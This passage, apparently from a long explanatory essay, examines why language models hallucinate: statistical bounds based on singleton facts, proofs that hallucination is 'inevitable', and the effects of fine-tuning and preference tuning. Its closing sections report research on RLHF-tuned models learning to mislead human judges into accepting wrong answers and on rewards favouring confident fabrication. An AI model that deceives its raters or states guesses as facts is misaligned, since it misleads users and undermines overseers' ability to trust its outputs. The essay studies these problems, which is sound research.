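Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The third term allows for unlucky samples.

OpenAI's paper illustrates the theorem with the claim that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The formula gives a weaker bound than this claim, which is the version most people repeat. With sr = 0.20, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the second term is 0.0055. The third term is 0.118 at a million examples, which leaves a bound of about 0.08. At 100 million examples it is 0.015, and the bound is about 0.18.

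| Training examples about birthdays | Lower bound for any model with δ = 0 | Upper bound for a model that memorises and guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The right-hand column comes from the other half of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks among all possible answers with equal probability. Its error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate for a model like this one, and most of the shortfall at a million examples comes from conservative constants in the proof. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least roughly 20 per cent only for very large samples, and it guarantees nothing below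 about 330,000 examples.

### Averages and particular questions

One objection is that a bound like this reveals little about any particular question. The version without prompts counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout, so a model could have a high error rate even if most of its sentences were true. OpenAI's paper accepts that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for open-ended writing.

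The version with prompts does better, but it still averages over questions, weighted by how often they come up in the training distribution. In the example with 1,000 statements, an ideal memoriser would have an overall error rate of 20 per cent, even though it would be right about all 240 people and wrong about almost everyone else.

Users also ask different questions from those the training text answers. Kalai and colleagues call their assumption of a single distribution unrealistic and add that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. The rates could also be lower, since people who asked only about the 40 famous names might never see a mistake.

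The formula also depends on the question with the fewest possible wrong answers, so a single yes-or-no question makes the second term equal to 2 and the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but it leaves out abstention.

The objection is therefore right about individual questions, but it doesn't undermine the explanation. The theorem is useful for comparing kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala prove a separate bound for each kind, and suggest that if half of all posts about who ate what and where appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. Whether a model gets an individual birthday right depends on whether the date was in the training data and whether the model retained it.

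### Letter counting and invented references

Models also make mistakes about things they had every chance to learn. For OpenAI's paper, researchers asked several chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 7. The models err because they read the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. Counting letters follows a rule, so a missing fact doesn't explain the errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out one letter at a time and correctly answered 1.

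The Is-It-Valid bound covers these errors too, because a poor language model is also poor at telling valid outputs from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two words before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only "out of" to predict the next word. If the two openings are equally common and the only continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time however much text it trains on.

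The theory has more trouble explaining why chatbots cite books and articles that don't exist, an error they are notorious for. A publication usually appears in several places, such as the author's website, a CV and other people's bibliographies, so the singleton rate for publications should be low. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged in their first paper that their theorem gives no reason to expect these errors, and Kalai and colleagues repeat the point in *Nature*. Both papers suggest that the network stores such facts poorly. It may have more parameters than there are articles in the world, but it also has to use them for everything else.

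Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this view in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models of increasing size on text made from a database of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They counted only errors where the correct answer appeared word for word in the training data. To reduce these errors to 5 per cent, they needed a model about ten times as large as the standard guideline for efficient use of computing power recommends.

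Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study the effect of limited memory. They treat remembering facts as telling which claims are on a list. Programmers have long done this with Bloom filters, compact structures that save space by occasionally accepting something that isn't on the list. Guo and Li prove that a model with limited capacity likewise makes the best use of its memory by giving high confidence to some false claims rather than abstaining or forgetting. This holds even with perfect data in a closed world, where the singleton theorem gives no reason to expect errors.

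*The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines two sources of error, facts that the model stored badly and facts that it never saw, in a single bound. A random birthday takes about 8.5 bits to store, so a memory too small for all the birthdays in the data will lose some, whether they appeared once or fifty times. Limited memory seems to explain invented references better than the singleton theorem does. It is still a statistical explanation, but the remedy would be different. A bigger model or a database of publications could help with badly stored facts, but neither a bigger model nor a database made from the same training text can supply a date that the text never gave.

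### What the proof assumes

Neither proof depends on the order in which a model writes text, so the bound also covers diffusion models, provided that their training kept δ small. OpenAI's paper compares writing token by token to the way people say one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala allow that limits on computation might lead transformers to begin text that they can't complete correctly, but they treat that as a separate cause of error.

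The assumption of error-free training text mostly strengthens the argument. It rules out the explanation that models only repeat errors they read, and the mistakes in real text should lead to more errors. Other simplifications could make the argument overstate how often models err. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and guess correctly about a day it never read about. Kalai and Vempala also mention that real documents contain several facts each, which might make models less likely to hallucinate than their idealised setting suggests.

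The theorem's biggest limitation is that it applies only to models with a small δ, which in practice means base models. OpenAI's paper describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. The theorem is therefore much narrower than those that are said to apply to every language model.

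Making a model less calibrated doesn't necessarily make it more truthful. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the setting without prompts and measure how often a model writes statements that weren't in its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this. A model that hallucinates must also be innovating, because the training data in this setting contain only true statements.

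This makes the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about what strangers had for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can write a new and correct inequality by following a rule. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) makes a similar distinction between transferable rules and atomic facts. For arbitrary facts, at least, the only safe options are to repeat what the data contained or to abstain.

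### Tests with singleton facts

Researchers cannot count how often every fact appears in a web-sized training set, so they test the theory on data they have made themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They took facts from the IMDb database, each naming an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 statements, in which some facts appeared many times and others once, and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

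The direction matches the theorem's prediction, but the slope is only about a half, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of about one. The lower slope is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration increased along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns didn't strictly check the inequality, and they found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets. A bigram model generates the year based only on the genre, so it can produce a false statement by combining parts of true ones. Some of its errors are therefore more like the trigram model's than like getting an unknown birthday wrong.

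They then fine-tuned four transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies with seven details each, including a birth date, a home town and an employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons made fewer things up.

In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times each in the last third of training. The singleton rate stayed at 27.65 per cent, but T5-Small's share of false statements fell by about 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same as before the repetition, while a model trained without it kept improving.

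The paper's headline figure of 40 per cent comes from a type of transformer that few chatbots now use. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer to current chatbots, the same treatment increased hallucination. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent instead, and doing both had no effect on any model. Miscalibration can therefore reduce hallucination, but only if it pushes the model towards facts it knows well.

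A model can also avoid falsehoods more easily when nobody has asked it a question. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in free writing, where a model can improve its score by returning to the biographies it has seen most often. That doesn't help a user who asks for the birthday of someone the model has seen less often. Miao and Kearns warn that their method could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

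The version of the theory published in *Nature* cites this study as largely corroborating it. That description is fair for the general relationship but less so for the numbers. The study also isn't entirely independent, because its listed reviewers are "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala.

### Models trained on invented biographies

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned pretrained models. To see errors develop from the beginning, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small transformer from scratch, with 44 million parameters not counting its word embeddings. They adapted a method from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which created 100,000 imaginary people and gave each random details such as a birth date, university and employer. Nearly all these details are independent of one another,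 so a model has to memorise them rather than infer them. Zucchet and colleagues described the same people repeatedly, in different words each time.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. It then stopped improving for a while, performing as well as an ideal guesser who knows these statistics but nothing about any individual. This plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. Finally, the model began to learn who had studied where. The same three phases appeared when the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which is more evidence that the problem isn't specific to transformers.

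Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who weren't in the training data. During the plateau, it sensibly spread its probability over the possible answers. As soon as it started learning facts about the people in that data, it became overconfident about people it hadn't been trained on and favoured particular wrong answers.

This is a problem for the idea that pretraining produces well-calibrated models, because a calibrated model would still spread its probability across many dates when given an unknown name. But the miscalibration doesn't prevent hallucination, since a confident wrong date is no better than a random one. It makes δ larger, which weakens the theorem's guarantee, but the errors happen anyway. The model was also less confident about people it hadn't seen than about those it had, so it still distinguished between them to some extent.

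Adding the missing people later was hard. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of the information it had stored about the original ones within the first few hundred steps, and by then it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped only partly.

These experiments used small models and rigid, artificial text that never showed anyone declining to answer. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a family of models whose training text did include such examples. The models were trained in one stage on synthetic text alone, with no separate fine-tuning or preference tuning. When asked about people and things outside the source material for that text, the largest model abstained 67 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a web-trained model of the same general design.

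That doesn't contradict the singleton theorem, which counts only questions that the training text would answer. If the text's responses to questions about unfamiliar names are abstentions, a model that imitates it should abstain too. Ordinary web text contains few such responses, because people who know nothing about an obscure scholar don't usually write about them. The two models differ in all of their training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to examples of abstention. But it suggests that a model can learn to abstain on unfamiliar subjects through next-token prediction alone, if somebody designs the text for that purpose.

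## The view that no language model can avoid false answers

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof that every language model must give some false answers, however it is built or trained. If so, teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar subjects could never be enough. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, note that Wikipedia and the press have both cited such results as a fundamental limit on language models. The proof is valid, but its definition of hallucination differs from the everyday one.

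### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu and colleagues treat a trained language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text and eventually returns another. They assume a ground truth that gives exactly one correct output for every input. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the ground truth on even one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The models go down the side of a table and all possible questions go along the top, with each model's answers filled in. The correct answers are then defined to differ from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on down the diagonal.

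| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **I don't know** |
| Made-up truth | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list now fails on at least one question, however long the list is. Further training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row. Xu and colleagues can also make each model fail on more questions. If the true answer to each question n differs from the answers of all the first n models, then model 100 fails on question 100 and every question after it.

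This truth is unusual because it depends on what the models answer, unlike a fact such as the capital of France. It is also computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right. The list can include every program that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), which according to Xu and colleagues covers all existing language models. But it can't include every program that always returns an answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument but wrongly describes a computable list of all computable models. If such a list existed, the made-up truth would be on it and would have to differ from itself.

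The theorem therefore guarantees that each model fails on some possible truth. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because the formal world in their proof is "a part of the real world". Their argument is most convincing for hard computations. One of their examples is listing every string of length n that uses two letters. There are 2ⁿ of them, more than a trillion when n is 40, so no polynomial-time model can list them all as n grows. Another is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no algorithm can do in every case.

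Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems that a model is computationally able to solve. It therefore doesn't explain wrong answers about birthdays, book titles or the meaning of PGGB.

### Declining to answer

Model 3 in the table answered "I don't know" to question 3. This is a hallucination under the theorem's definition because it isn't the one correct output, but it isn't a false answer in the everyday sense.

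OpenAI's system uses a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither can help. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates in the everyday sense, but under Xu and colleagues' definition it hallucinates on nearly every question anyone could type.

Xu and colleagues accept part of this point: "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." They reply that a useful model must eventually answer something outside its training data, and that its answer will then be wrong in some formal world. But a calculator is also wrong in a formal world where 3 + 8 is 12, and users care whether an answer is wrong in the actual world.

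A model can avoid false answers even on problems that no algorithm can solve. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer correctly for every program, but an algorithm could run the program for an hour, then answer "yes" if it stopped and "I don't know" if it didn't. It would never give a false answer, though it would leave many questions unanswered.

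*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) conflates the two kinds of failure more openly. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces would contradict the request, and the paper treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. Refusing does fail the task, but "I can't do that" is also a true and sensible reply.

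### Failing on infinitely many questions, but rarely

A proof that a model fails on some questions, or even on infinitely many, doesn't show how often users will ask those questions. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users see a failure less than once in a million questions.

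Suzuki and colleagues make this argument precise. They strengthen the negative result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because that program would be a model that never fails. They also prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of failure arbitrarily small. This holds for any ground truth that gives each question at least one acceptable answer, and for any fixed distribution of questions.

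Suzuki and colleagues' training method stores the questions and answers from its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. They don't recommend using it, and they acknowledge that it can need a huge amount of data. The amount grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They also show that no other method can do much better in the worst case, where nothing is known about how questions relate to their answers.

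So the positive theorem is about as remote from practice as the negative one. Still, Suzuki and colleagues seem right to draw from it the modest conclusion that if a real model hallucinates often, the explanation lies in its data or algorithm, not in the diagonal argument.

The memoriser is also a better counterexample than they suggest. It fails only by returning an empty string, so if its training data are correct, it never gives a false answer, even with very little data. Its failure rate is the share of questions it hasn't seen, and the extra data only make empty strings rarer.

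Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that gives every string some probability, as language models commonly do, will necessarily hallucinate with some probability. If that probability is tiny, hallucinations will be rare. They also warn that their bound for calibrated base models does not prove that hallucination is inevitable, although others have cited it as proof.

### Valid statements and full coverage

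OpenAI's system avoids errors by answering very few questions. Another group of theorems concerns how much a model must omit to avoid producing any false statements.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set this up as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true statements about a subject. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time, eventually showing every one. After each example, an algorithm must produce a member that the adversary hasn't shown yet. Nobody tells it whether it was right. The algorithm succeeds if it makes no mistakes after some point.

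Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that no algorithm can reliably identify which language the adversary picked, even for quite simple lists of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem is that an algorithm can still generate valid members of that language for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm can go beyond its examples and eventually stop producing anything false.

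Avoiding false answers can reduce coverage, because some answers that might be correct aren't safe to give. Suppose one candidate language is the set of all whole numbers, including the negative ones, and each of the others contains every whole number from some starting point upwards. The adversary reveals 5, 3 and 4. Answering 6 is safe because every candidate that contains these examples also contains 6, but answering 2 isn't, because the language might start at 3.

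An algorithm that always adds one to the largest number it has seen will never make a mistake. But if the language is all the whole numbers, the algorithm will never produce anything below the lowest example. More examples don't solve this, because any finite set of them has a lowest number, and the language might start there.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm behaves similarly. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, it keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far down the chain. Eventually the true language joins the chain, and every later candidate is a subset of it. The output is then valid, but may come from an ever smaller part of the true language.

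Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that in most cases no better algorithm could avoid this sacrifice. They replace the adversary with random examples and require a model to be able to produce every unseen member of the language and nothing else. The range of possible outputs of such a model would reveal which language it had learned, which is impossible for lists where Gold and Angluin's problem is unsolvable. The proof needs a way to check whether a model could ever produce a given string, and they show that this check is always possible for models that write one token at a time.

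Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a related result without assuming anything about how the algorithm produces its output, so the trade-off isn't specific to token-by-token generation. They also require less of the algorithm. The examples stop at some point and the algorithm continues without them, but the examples and all its output, from before and after that point, only have to cover the whole language together. Even this is impossible for some lists of very simple languages.

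Full coverage is a demanding standard, however. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that, for every countable list of languages, eventually stops making mistakes and still covers at least half of the language, measured by density. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may use up the rest as examples. Panigrahi and colleagues then study algorithms that keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. Allowing these mistakes makes more lists solvable, but all the added lists are uncountable. The languages that computer programs can describe form a countable list, so an algorithm in this model need not keep hallucinating about them.

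Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that validity and full coverage are both achievable for every countable list if the training data include invalid strings labelled as such. In the example with whole numbers, learning that 2 is invalid and 3 is valid is enough. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such labels, although people can label only a small fraction of the false statements a chatbot might make.

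For a chatbot, giving up coverage would mean abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly. The theorems show that a model may have to do this to avoid falsehoods, but they don't show that it is unable to do so.

### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava's theorem about innovation, or output that wasn't in the training data, seems to leave less room for a model to avoid false answers. The theorem assumes that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

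Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million plausible statements that the model hasn't seen. Each unseen statement then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If the model gives any of them a nonzero probability, there is at least a 99.9 per cent chance that it sometimes hallucinates.

Das and Srivastava also bound how often this happens. Let K be the maximum number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

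share of output that is false ≥ share of output that is new × (1 − K/(δU))

If δ is 0.05, the expression in brackets is 1 − 1,000/50,000, or 0.98. So if a tenth of a model's output is new, with 95 per cent probability at least 9.8 per cent of its output is false. The model can spread its new output over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too.

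Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions, this one doesn't weaken as the training set grows.

OpenAI's database never produces unseen statements, so it can avoid all errors without contradicting the theorem. Its calculator does produce unseen statements, but makes no mistakes because arithmetic violates the theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

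Das and Srivastava tested the connection between innovation and hallucination on simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge the output. The rates of innovation and hallucination rose together. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether its claims were true, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

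### What the theorems imply for ordinary questions

None of these theorems prevents a model from correctly answering what PGGB stands for, because any program can store an answer that short. If questions have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and one enormous table could in principle hold a correct answer to every question that has one. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out this table because it needs infinitely many questions. In practice, nobody can build the table because nobody knows all the answers and no computer could store them.

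Some limits do apply to ordinary questions. A stranger's birthday may be missing from everything a model has access to, and some computations would take any model too long. In both cases the model can't give the correct answer, but it has to give a false one only if it isn't allowed to abstain.

The popular claim that hallucination is inevitable confuses these two kinds of failure. In each theorem, one leads to the other only if the model must answer every question, cover every truth, or make new claims without being able to tell which are true. Developers might want a chatbot to do some of these things, but the theorems don't require them to build one that does.

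A general assistant that answers unfamiliar questions will probably always make some mistakes, because a database and a calculator can't do most of what people want from it. But that is a practical judgement about how often users would accept a model declining to answer. The theorems don't imply that mistakes must be as common as they are in current models, or that a model must state its guesses as facts.

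## The view that tuning and scoring teach models to guess

A model that is free to abstain need not give false answers, so perhaps chatbots give them because of how developers tune and test models. This view combines three claims that people often treat as one. Supervised fine-tuning may train a model to imitate answers that rely on facts it never learned, and so teach it to answer even when it doesn't know. Preference tuning may make a model sound sure because raters like answers that sound sure. Most tests give no credit for abstaining, which makes guessing the best way to get a high score. The distinction matters because a developer could fix every example answer and still end up with a model that guesses if the rewards in later training favour guessing.

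### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training a model on even correct answers can teach it to make things up. The Decoder's report of the talk illustrates this with *Star Wars*. If the pretraining text covered the films, a training example that gives their genre as "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to state something it has already stored. But if the text never mentioned the spin-off about Han Solo, the model has nothing stored to match an example that correctly gives the title, *Solo*. From many examples like this, it can learn to produce a title whenever somebody asks for one. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which kind they are writing, because they don't know what the model has stored.

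Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test of a closely related idea. They first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer correctly. They collected 170 answers to each question under varied prompts and called the fact unknown if none was right. For example, when asked where a place called Benedict is, the model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

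The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training early, before it had learned many of the unknown facts, those facts did little harm. But when they trained it on unknown facts alone until it had learned them all, its accuracy on separate facts that it had known well fell from 96 per cent at the early stopping point to 56 per cent at the end. When they trained it on facts it already knew well instead, this figure stayed at about 98 per cent.

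These errors were on questions the model could previously answer, whereas Schulman was worried about questions it had never been able to answer. Another of Gekhman and colleagues' experiments comes closer to his concern. Half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, and the researchers replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The tuned model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. When tuned on the original answers, it had attempted every question and got 43 per cent right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36 per cent.

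Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested Schulman's idea more directly. They reasoned that a model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar question, but can still reduce its training loss by learning what responses to such questions usually look like. It should then give that kind of response to new unfamiliar questions. In one test they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards a 50/50 split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

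Kang and colleagues then tried three ways of labelling trivia questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. A third model saw just as many examples of "I don't know", but they were spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and its abstentions were unrelated to what it knew. So examples of abstention help only if they match the gaps in what that particular model knows. Schulman had thought that imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can teach both, at least for short questions, if somebody first finds out what the model knows.

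### Forgetting and guessing

Later experiments complicate the explanation for the errors Gekhman and colleagues found. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the basic experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers left the new facts out.

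Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which countries they were in. When a place had a plausible name, such as Bergadena in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the place had a random label, such as Loc_fcfb42, there was almost no damage, even after a million new facts. This suggests that the model isn't simply learning to answer without knowledge, because the random labels should then have done the same damage. The new facts seem to overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier predictions cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

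That is good evidence against Schulman's explanation of the forgotten facts. But Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning, so their result provides little evidence about questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning could well damage some of a model's knowledge and also teach it to guess confidently when it lacks the answer.

The mix of training examples also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. When every training fact of one type, such as degree subject, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy fell much less when the training set kept some familiar facts of that type. Adding a few familiar facts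 near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 4B on real data, which are messier than lists of birth years. They used 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and split each example answer into separate claims. For each claim that called for factual knowledge, they wrote five questions. If the base model couldn't supply the claim consistently, another model rewrote the example without it. This removed about a fifth of these claims. The researchers then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia.

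| Training of Qwen3 4B | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the original examples | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the rewritten examples | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's own full post-training | 243 | 6,100 | 4,000 | 60.5% |

Removing a fifth of the claims from a small training set cut the unsupported claims in the model's answers by more than three-quarters, but it also halved the number of supported ones. The new refusals were nearly all about people whom the ordinary model had got wrong. The rewriting program could also turn a training example into a refusal if too little of it was left after the removals, so some of the improvement may come from showing the model how to refuse. A different filter, which deleted claims the base model gave a low probability, raised the share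 of supported claims only to 45.1 per cent and produced three refusals.

The last row of the table suggests that tuning doesn't always teach guessing. Alibaba's finished model refused about as often as the model trained on rewritten examples and made more than twice as many supported claims. Alibaba's training went well beyond a few thousand conversations, so the comparison can't show which part of it helped. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 also tried to match their fine-tuning examples to what the base model had learned, so this problem may be smaller in newer chatbots than in those of 2023.

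### How a small taste for confidence grows

Preference tuning could teach guessing even if every example answer were within the model's knowledge. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that confident fabrication is "a structural consequence" of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He says raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to sound knowledgeable even when they lack the knowledge. One of his examples is a chatbot that gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then said when challenged that it had no access to a clock. But a base model would probably also give a time, since people who answer that question in writing usually do. The example therefore can't show that raters are to blame, and DeVilling offers no measurements of what raters prefer.

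The mathematics does show how even a weak preference could have a large effect. A reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard method, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the scores of two answers A and B predict which one a rater will choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and choose the confident one 62 per cent of the time. In the best fit, the confident answer's score is higher than the other's by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

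The developer then tunes the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the tuned model's probability. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. That means r − β · log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer, which gives

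π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Raters who only slightly favour confidence can produce a model that almost never hedges. Suppose the starting model answers a question confidently 10 per cent of the time and hedges otherwise. With β at 0.1, the bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 16 to 1, so the tuned model answers confidently 94 per cent of the time.

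The size of the effect depends heavily on β. The same bonus would raise the share of confident answers from 10 to 23 per cent at a β of 0.5, and to only 15 per cent at a β of 1. Real training also stops short of the optimum. The formula works just as strongly in the other direction. With the original β, if raters recognise the confident answer as false and mark it down to 0.5 below the hedged one, its odds fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 1,300.

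### Do raters and reward models like confidence?

Raters do seem to prefer confident answers, as the argument requires. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), examined human comparisons that developers use for preference tuning and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), found a similar bias in reward models, which tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

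*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which people sometimes cite alongside this work, studies length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, but doesn't measure confidence. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions so that one version had more of it, then compared the choices of reward models with those of human judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They especially favored vague answers, such as the statement that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", where people preferred specifics.

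There is evidence that reward models can exaggerate a slight pattern in their training data, which lends some support to the view that tuning encourages hallucination. In one sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it just 54.4 per cent of the time, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more than the human judges did. But a reward for vagueness should steer a model away from the specific false dates and names that make up most hallucinations. A chatbot could still learn to be both vague and sure of itself.

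A more serious worry is that tuning may teach a model to persuade raters without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Preference tuning made the models better at convincing the judges but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

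Neither task involves recalling obscure facts, so the study doesn't directly test why models invent birthdays. But it shows what can happen when raters don't have the time or means to check answers. Schulman had made the same point in his talk, saying that this kind of feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

### Where preference tuning reduces falsehoods

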